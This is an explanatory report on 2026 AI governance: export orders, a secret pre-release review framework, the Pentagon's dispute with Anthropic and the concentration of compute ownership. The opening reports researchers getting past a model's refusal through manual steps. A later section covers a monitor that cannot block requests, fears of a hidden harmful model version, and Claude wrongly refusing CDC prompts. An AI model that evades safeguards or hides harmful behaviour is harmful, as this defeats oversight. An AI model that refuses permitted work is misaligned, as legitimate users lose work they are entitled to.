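The administration acted after researchers at Amazon and another security researcher reported getting around Fable's safeguards within days of its release. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the government reasoned that if researchers in the United States could do this, so could the country's adversaries. The worry had some basis, since Anthropic had written ten days earlier that it knew of no safeguards good enough for a general release.

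The bypass seems to have achieved little, though. The researchers had asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable refused at first, but through a series of manual steps they got it to write scripts that tested whether a repair worked. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who has advised on an international export-control agreement, read the research and considers this ordinary defensive work. Anthropic reported that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same.

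Moussouris got the research from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in her conclusion. But dozens of other security specialists agreed with her in an open letter to the Commerce Secretary and the National Cyber Director. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, led the letter effort. According to SC Media, the letter described models of this class as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories listed other models that could reproduce the results, including one of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi models.

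If they were right, the order did not keep this ability from a foreign intelligence service, which could have used Kimi. But the order took Fable and Mythos away from the people defending American networks, a drawback the signatories stressed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The order was a poor remedy, though officials could fairly worry about Fable because the first successful bypass rarely shows the worst that a bypass can do. The order was not meant to stop an American criminal from using the same method. It also covered Mythos 5, whose safeguards were looser by design, so a flaw in Fable's protection revealed little about Mythos 5. The government could first have asked for a repair like the classifier that Anthropic later added, and the lawmakers wanted to know whether it had.

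On the public evidence, the order looks disproportionate, though officials may have had classified evidence that changes this assessment. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may warrant export restrictions, questioned whether hostility towards Anthropic had played a part. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. In its statement, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

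### GPT-5.6 and the "trusted partner" list

Later in June, two White House offices asked, but did not order, OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

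OpenAI agreed and began with about 20 partners. Sam Altman told employees this was "not our preferred long term model". He spoke to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. Lutnick's department had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had a strong reason to accept a request it could legally have refused. The general release followed on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026).

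In mid-July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws like the one the executive order had called for. CNBC reported that the government would also use it to approve the partner lists for new models, including those in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation is voluntary. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* says the denial is hard to reconcile with what happened in June.

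Both accounts could be literally true. Approving the first users of a model is different from approving its release, and a company can volunteer for a process in which officials then reject some of its partners. But CNBC's account relies on anonymous sources, two according to The Next Web and one according to Quartz (2026). The executive order only provides for developers to "collaborate" with the government on the choice of partners, which does not give the government a veto.

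By September, companies wanted to be on the list but did not know how to get on it. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital or security firm that officials left out could not use it to demand a place or an explanation.

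### The August framework

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by 3 August. The administration discussed it with selected companies the next day but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would receive the details. Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings and spoke to reporters, particularly for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

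| | Published executive order | Press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the NSA director designates after a classified test of cyber abilities | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither clearly defined |
| Open models | No exemption | Excluded |
| Government preview | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | 30 days, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
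| Choice of early users | Developer and government together | Government approval, according to CNBC; the White House denies approving releases |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary, but officials have asked companies to restrict particular models |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework. According to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), they persuaded the White House to let developers keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a product, without government interference. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours such companies. Most small developers may never notice, because their models are too weak for the framework to cover. The disadvantage is greatest for a company just reaching the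 frontier, which has to plan a launch around a threshold it has not seen.

The government has a better reason to keep the test itself secret. If it published the exact tasks, developers could train for them and attackers would learn which abilities worry officials. That does not explain why the rules on who takes part, how long a review lasts and how officials choose partners also have to be secret. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Fortune, called the decision "baffling".

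Because the framework excludes open models, a developer that plans to publish a model's weights for good apparently avoids review, while one that keeps its model on its own servers, where it can still fix or withdraw it, faces one. An analyst quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism" and restrictions on Chinese models as a separate fight. The government has considered such restrictions, including a trade blacklist called the Entity List and a rule making US companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches.

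### The process in November and December 2026

A developer of a hosted frontier model can now ask the government whether the model is covered, lend it to officials for up to 30 days, agree on the first partners and then release it more widely. Neither the company nor the government has to disclose a review. In *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September, CBS News found no sign of when the framework might appear, and the White House does not seem to have published it since. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many models have been reviewed, or whether officials have turned partners away. Altman has said that OpenAI submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

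The NSA has a central role. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director would not name the participating companies. The clearest published example of the government helping to choose users is still its part in reviewing applications for Anthropic's Specialized Access.

CAISI, which did much of the government's public testing, has become weaker and less independent. The administration has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to an Associated Press report, published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the centre has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Its yearly allocation of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said staff were recently told to report informally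 to a White House office. Some observers think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while critics worry that political staff could alter its findings. Outsiders would struggle to detect such changes because the centre no longer publishes its research.

The White House Accord, which the administration and leading companies agreed in late September, does not decide who may use a model. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the administration and six companies set on 3 December, none of which limits whom a company may serve. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for internal controls and aim to have independent directors review its compliance.

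Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says the administration wants to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime", according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*. But the Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June, so a developer that ignored an informal request would risk a binding order.

### Britain's lost and restored access

Foreign users lost access to Fable and Mythos in June because of an order their own governments had no part in. The next restriction, in September, affected a foreign government directly. The Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute their newest models until the US government had tested them. The institute had tested Fable and Mythos before their release, according to a British minister speaking in the House of Lords.

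Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which relays a Politico report, quotes a senior American official who called this the policy for every new frontier model. The official said the government wanted to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. That makes some sense, since a model that finds flaws in American networks could reveal them to anyone who uses it first. But the British institute also finds ways around a model's safeguards, and a developer has more time to fix those weaknesses before release than after.

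Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations and did not give it to the institute. In an announcement quoted by the Greek outlet Enikos in *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to reach more partners in the US and abroad. The institute kept some early access to other models, testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

The administration reversed its position in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the institute would again be able to test leading models early. Asked how long this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

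A paper from the University of Surrey advises countries in this position to negotiate guarantees between governments rather than rely on commercial contracts. This makes sense because Anthropic could not have honoured a British contract in June without breaking American law. A promise from Washington would be harder to break quietly, though a future administration could still withdraw it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* warns of a broader change, in which governments treat access to models as a national security matter and make decisions about it out of public view.

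### China's draft export rules

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft from its Ministry of Commerce lists 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies would need approval to deploy restricted models overseas, but not to let foreigners use them through a website, an app or an API.

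The American order in June cut off foreigners who only sent requests to a model, whereas the Chinese draft allows those requests and controls the movement of the technology itself. Under the draft, a programmer in Singapore could keep sending requests to Alibaba's servers in China. Alibaba would need permission to install a restricted model in a data centre in Singapore, even if the programmer noticed no difference.

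The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, so it would not affect the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified procedure. The ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export and that preventing misuse is one of its aims.

The draft as written poses little risk to foreign companies that depend on Chinese weights, but the ministry could later make the simplified procedure stricter, once developers are used to going through it. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

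### Bills that would let the US government block a release

The executive order gives the US government no power to stop a release, and export law is a clumsy substitute because it covers foreigners but not Americans. By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to create that power directly. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the news site Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

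Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on releases because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator did nothing, the model would stay unreleased. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also allow the government to block a model, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Without such standards, developers would find it harder to predict the government's decision or show that it was wrong. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could learn of a danger well before the planned release. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

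Any of these laws would give developers a clearer process than Anthropic had in June, but pre-release testing would not necessarily have prevented that episode. Anthropic had worked with the US government, the British institute and private testers for weeks before it launched Fable 5, and researchers still reported a bypass within days. A regulator would therefore need rules for withdrawing a model it had already approved, including how much evidence a withdrawal requires and how long the developer has to fix the model.

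None of the proposals is law. Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements, although Reuters saw signs in October that his position was shifting (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.

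## Disputes over military and government use

Governments buy AI models as well as regulating them, and developers attach conditions to those sales. Any customer that dislikes a developer's usage policy can negotiate or buy elsewhere, but a government can also punish the developer. In 2026 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, punished Anthropic in this way, and two courts have since disagreed about whether it acted lawfully.

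### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the defence department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the public one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

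These limits allowed a great deal of military work. Claude was reportedly used in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to an Al Jazeera report cited in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available to it and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

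On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept that language. Otherwise he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

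Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

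### Two designations and two rulings

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws: a procurement statute known as Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The company had to challenge the designations in separate courts.

| | Federal court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
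| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Do Anthropic's restrictions count? | No, because the law concerns sabotage and subversion | Yes, because training limits into a model "manipulates" it |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, Anthropic had refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |
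| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin relied heavily on the government's statements. In a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions, Michael said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had not seriously considered milder measures, and the required risk assessment came from the wrong official. The government also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic. Lin's order still leaves the department free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

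The appeals court in Washington interpreted a broader law. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product, regardless of the supplier's motive. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that a contractor must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. CCIA, a technology trade association, similarly warns of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

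The difference between the statutes explains much of the split, but not the disagreement about motive. Lin's account seems more convincing for the measures as a whole. A refusal to accept a contract term could explain why the department removed Claude from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using it, or why a company that makes boots for the army could not buy Claude for its accountants.

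### Where the dispute stands

The FASCSA designation remains in force, so defence contractors still have to keep Claude out of covered work. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reported in October that there had been no further action in the California case since Lin's permanent injunction.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case over the supply chain label. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to agree to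 a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Meanwhile the department has been replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the department planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a supply-chain risk and that the department did not use Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two in the court record.

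Anthropic's relations with the rest of the government are better. It discussed Mythos with senior White House officials in April and was among the companies that met the administration on 3 December to discuss the White House Accord, as CNA reports.

### The terms other developers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's punishment, according to KMUW's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). According to an excerpt OpenAI published soon afterwards, the contract allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes. It prohibited the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy already required human control.

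In July OpenAI described its limits more firmly, saying its contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems" and none for mass domestic surveillance or high-stakes automated decisions (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). These limits appear to include almost the same two bans that Anthropic had insisted on. But if the February wording still applies, the ban on autonomous weapons forbids only what the government's own rules forbid. Amodei told his staff in February that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", though he was speaking as a competitor who had just lost the business.

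Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so Google and xAI, now part of SpaceX, presumably had to accept "any lawful use" as well. Press reports in February said that xAI had agreed to that standard for classified work, and reports in April said that Google's classified agreement also covers any lawful government purpose. Google's agreement reportedly says that the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. This wording is weaker than a ban, and the agreement reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations. Contract records for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which The Intercept obtained by suing the government, may provide more detail. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes a close relationship between the military and all four companies.

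### "Any lawful use" and a list of bans

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the government's lawyers decide whether a use is allowed, and what is allowed changes whenever the law or their reading of it changes. A contract that lists banned uses forbids them even if they are legal, and the list stays the same until both sides agree to change it.

Suppose the department buys phone-location and shopping records on a million Americans to find anyone who may be in contact with a foreign intelligence service. If an analyst needed ten minutes per person, the search would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Few agencies would attempt it, so a shortage of staff has protected people's privacy even where the law did not. Many copies of a model working at once might finish the search in days.

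The law on such a search is unsettled. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to obtain long-term location records from a phone company, but government agencies have argued that they can buy similar data from brokers without one. The department's own rules limit what its intelligence units may collect about Americans. If its lawyers approved the search anyway, an "any lawful use" clause would allow it, but Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance would probably forbid it. Both policies would allow a search of the records of 20 people under investigation for spying. For cases between those two examples, someone has to decide how many people make surveillance "mass", because the term doesn't specify a number.

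Suppose a drone is hunting for missile launchers and the enemy jams its radio. If an officer had to confirm each target, the drone could not fire. Both kinds of contract would let a model help the officer choose targets, but Anthropic's ban applies if the model on board selects a vehicle and attacks it without human approval. American law does not prohibit such weapons outright. Commanders must follow the laws of war, and department policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, with senior officials reviewing many autonomous designs. Once a design has passed that review, a contract allowing "any lawful use" permits it.

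A ban would still need a careful definition. An officer who approves 100 targets in ten minutes has six seconds for each. That satisfies a rule that a person must approve every strike, but it leaves little time for judgement.

### Who should decide

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. There is a serious democratic argument behind this, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive, and a country whose suppliers each set their own conditions would have its defence policy set by people nobody elected. Thayer (2026) makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure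 what will work. The appeals court shared this worry, saying that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" as expected.

Anthropic responds that it never claimed a right to direct operations. It stated two limits in advance and offered to leave if the department found them unacceptable. A company's refusal to sell a product for some purpose does not stop the government from pursuing that purpose with another supplier. Refusal also matters more where the law is behind the technology, because "lawful" may mean only that Congress has not considered the question.

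The government's argument is strongest when a company has taken a contract and disputes its meaning during a war. Michael said that Anthropic had suggested the department could call it in real time to request exceptions, which would be unworkable in combat. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. The argument is much weaker against a company that refuses beforehand, because the department can buy something else. Neither ruling disputes that right. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, and few suppliers could afford to refuse if they faced such losses.

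Limits set by companies are still a poor substitute for legislation. OpenAI replaced Anthropic within hours, so Americans' protection against mass surveillance depended on the terms of OpenAI's contract. A law would bind the department whichever model it used. OpenAI says that it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and that companies should help inform these decisions, "not make them alone".

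### What a developer can see or stop on a classified network

Anthropic could not have enforced its two bans by watching for violations. If an officer asks Claude Gov to help with mass surveillance, the request stays inside the government's systems, where Anthropic cannot read it. A monitor gives the request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the score and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot alter the model or shut it down. Unless someone tells the company about the breach, it has no reason to complain.

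Anthropic's main influence comes before delivery, because training can make a model refuse some requests. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic and its partners then worked to fix the problem. The appeals court was referring to this sort of refusal when it wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract through training. Lin described the usage policy as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement. The two descriptions are compatible if she meant that Anthropic cannot step in after delivery.

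The government first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. It later dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might hide something harmful in a future version. The department tests each new model before using it, but government lawyers told Lin that models are too large and opaque to inspect like ordinary hardware. The concern is reasonable, though the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. After delivery, a developer can sue over a breach it has learned about or decline to supply the next version.

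### How open-weight models affect the bargaining

Open-weight models weaken even that last threat, because the department can run a permissively licensed one on its own classified network without any supplier's permission.

The department is unlikely to trust the leading Chinese models with targeting, however, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier. A developer that refuses a military use can therefore expect to set the department back by about six months, but only if every other leading company also refuses. In February the other companies did not refuse, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

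A developer has more bargaining power when its model can do something no alternative can. In May, two months after declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws.

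## Who owns the computing power

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware that runs their models and rent most of it, largely from companies that also build competing models. A developer can therefore lose access to chips, much as its customers can lose access to a model. The amount of compute it can rent also limits how many people it can serve.

### From chip to model

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. The chips also need fast memory from companies such as South Korea's SK Hynix. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, places TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix at chokepoints in the supply chain. Google and Amazon design their own chips, called TPUs and Trainium. The American chip company Broadcom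 helps Google make and sell TPUs.

A cloud company buys the finished chips and installs them in a data centre, which it may own or lease. It then rents the chips to developers. Google designs chips, runs data centres, rents out computing power and builds Gemini, so it can earn money from a rival's growth while competing with that rival.

A developer that rents chips doesn't have to raise tens of billions of dollars at once, and a short contract lets it move to better chips when they appear. But the owner decides who gets the chips when the contract ends. A long contract can also leave the renter with much of an owner's risk but without an owner's control, because it can commit the renter to paying for ten years whether or not it uses the chips.

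Elon Musk's xAI was the main exception among the leading independent developers because it owned most of its compute. After joining SpaceX, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rent for Colossus 1 and part of a second site at up to $15 billion a year.

### Shares by company and country

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100. It divides a chip's maximum 8-bit calculations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s.

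By this measure, companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million of them. The shares below combine several of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Owner, end of 2025 | Share of the world's AI compute |
|---|---|
| Google | About 25% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | About 35% |
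| Meta | About 11% |
| xAI | About 3% |
| All Chinese companies | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else | About 21% |

The five large American companies in the table owned 71% of the computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In another summary, Epoch AI puts their share at about two-thirds, which gives some idea of the uncertainty.

Few companies disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with a rough count based on chip makers' revenue and prices. Nvidia has said that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, so Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It then runs the calculation many times with different assumptions to get a range. For Google's TPUs alone, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents.

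The Chinese share leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also counts chips by owner rather than by location. A 2025 study of AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75% of computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The study covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, so the chip-sales figures are a better guide to ownership.

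The companies that use computing power are not always the ones that own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five leading developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
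| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These five probably used less than half of the compute then in operation. The rest ran smaller developers' models, open-weight models and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, among other things. OpenAI and Anthropic were increasing their compute faster than the world total was growing, so their share has probably risen since.

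### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

When market shares are measured in percent, a monopoly scores 10,000 and a market split equally among ten companies scores 1,000. US antitrust agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated above 1,000 and highly concentrated above 1,800.

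To calculate the index for AI compute, the 35% that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle hold together has to be split. If they hold 17%, 12% and 6%, an illustrative division, the named companies contribute:

25² + 17² + 12² + 11² + 6² + 3² = 1,224

The many smaller owners add perhaps 25 points, for a total of about 1,250. Other plausible splits give totals between 1,200 and 1,400, so ownership of AI compute is moderately concentrated by this standard.

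The result depends heavily on how the market is defined, however.

| Market | Index |
|---|---|
| AI compute, by owning company | About 1,250 |
| Compute used by the five leading developers, counting only those five | About 2,200 |
| Installed compute, by chip designer (mid-2026) | At least 2,500 |
| AI compute, by the owner's country | At least 5,500 |

*Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips alone provided half of the world's peak AI compute, and the chip designers' figure follows from that estimate. The country figure matters most to a French company worried about another American export order, because five separate American suppliers would all have to obey the same government.

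The index also treats owners as independent, although Google owns part of Anthropic. It counts chips that their owners don't rent out, such as Meta's. It leaves out the cost of switching, which can be high for a developer whose software is written for one kind of chip.

Raw compute is also an imperfect measure. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates how many requests from AI agents the world's chips could serve at once, which depends on memory and connections as well as calculation. That capacity grew 4.6 times between mid-2025 and mid-2026, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. Owners of the newest Nvidia systems therefore have a larger share of useful capacity than of the H100 count. But Li's index is theoretical, and in a test with Kimi K3 the newest systems produced only about half the predicted output.

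### How money, chips and shares circulate

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for compute. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Mint reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts.

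Anthropic has $70.7 billion in bills due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and credit lines at the end of September, before its public offering, so it can pay these bills even if its growth stops. To pay later bills, it will need continued growth or new investors.

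Several of the companies Anthropic has to pay also finance it. The table takes the minimum payments to cloud companies from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and most of the financing information from Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | What the supplier provides in return, besides compute |
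|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by 2033 | $10 billion for shares in March 2026, and up to $20 billion more |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by 2036 | $5 billion for shares in April 2026, and up to $15 billion more |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by 2033 | Existing shareholder |
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent for TPUs | Up to $42 billion in loans towards the rent |

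Amazon releases its additional money in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can spend the money on Amazon's cloud, which increases Amazon's revenue. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier is partly paying for its own sales. The amounts in the table suggest that the deals are only partly circular. Google's new financing is at most $30 billion, about a quarter of the minimum that Anthropic owes Google, so Anthropic's customers and other investors have to provide the rest.

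In a $63 billion deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone finance a new company that buys Broadcom's chips and equipment and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding, 72.5% would be $29 billion, so Broadcom would owe the lenders $9 billion if the equipment sold for $20 billion. Broadcom can also lend Anthropic money for the rent, at 9% interest or more, through notes that may convert into shares.

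This arrangement shifts risk from the lenders to Broadcom. If demand for Claude collapsed, Broadcom could lose a customer, pay out on its guarantee and hold notes from a failing company at the same time. TPUs would also be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to someone else, because fewer developers use them.

In one of OpenAI's deals, the customer can acquire shares in the supplier, rather than the other way around. When OpenAI agreed to use six gigawatts of AMD's chips, AMD gave it the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, as Heffernan (2026) describes in *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*.

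### What a supplier could do

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's. They may also "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Google could infer from a large chip order, for example, roughly when Anthropic plans to expand. When new TPUs are scarce, Google can also choose whether to use them for Gemini or sell more capacity to Anthropic.

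The contracts restrict what a supplier can do with capacity it has already promised, and they restrict Anthropic even more. Anthropic can leave its agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them, even if it uses less capacity than it expected. The exception is some undelivered capacity at Microsoft.

SpaceX has more freedom to withdraw its computing power. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. Once all the capacity is running, it will pay about $3.1 billion a month, twice its monthly spending on all compute in the first half of 2026. After initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. If SpaceX cancelled, Musk could use the chips for his own models, and Anthropic would have those 90 days to replace them.

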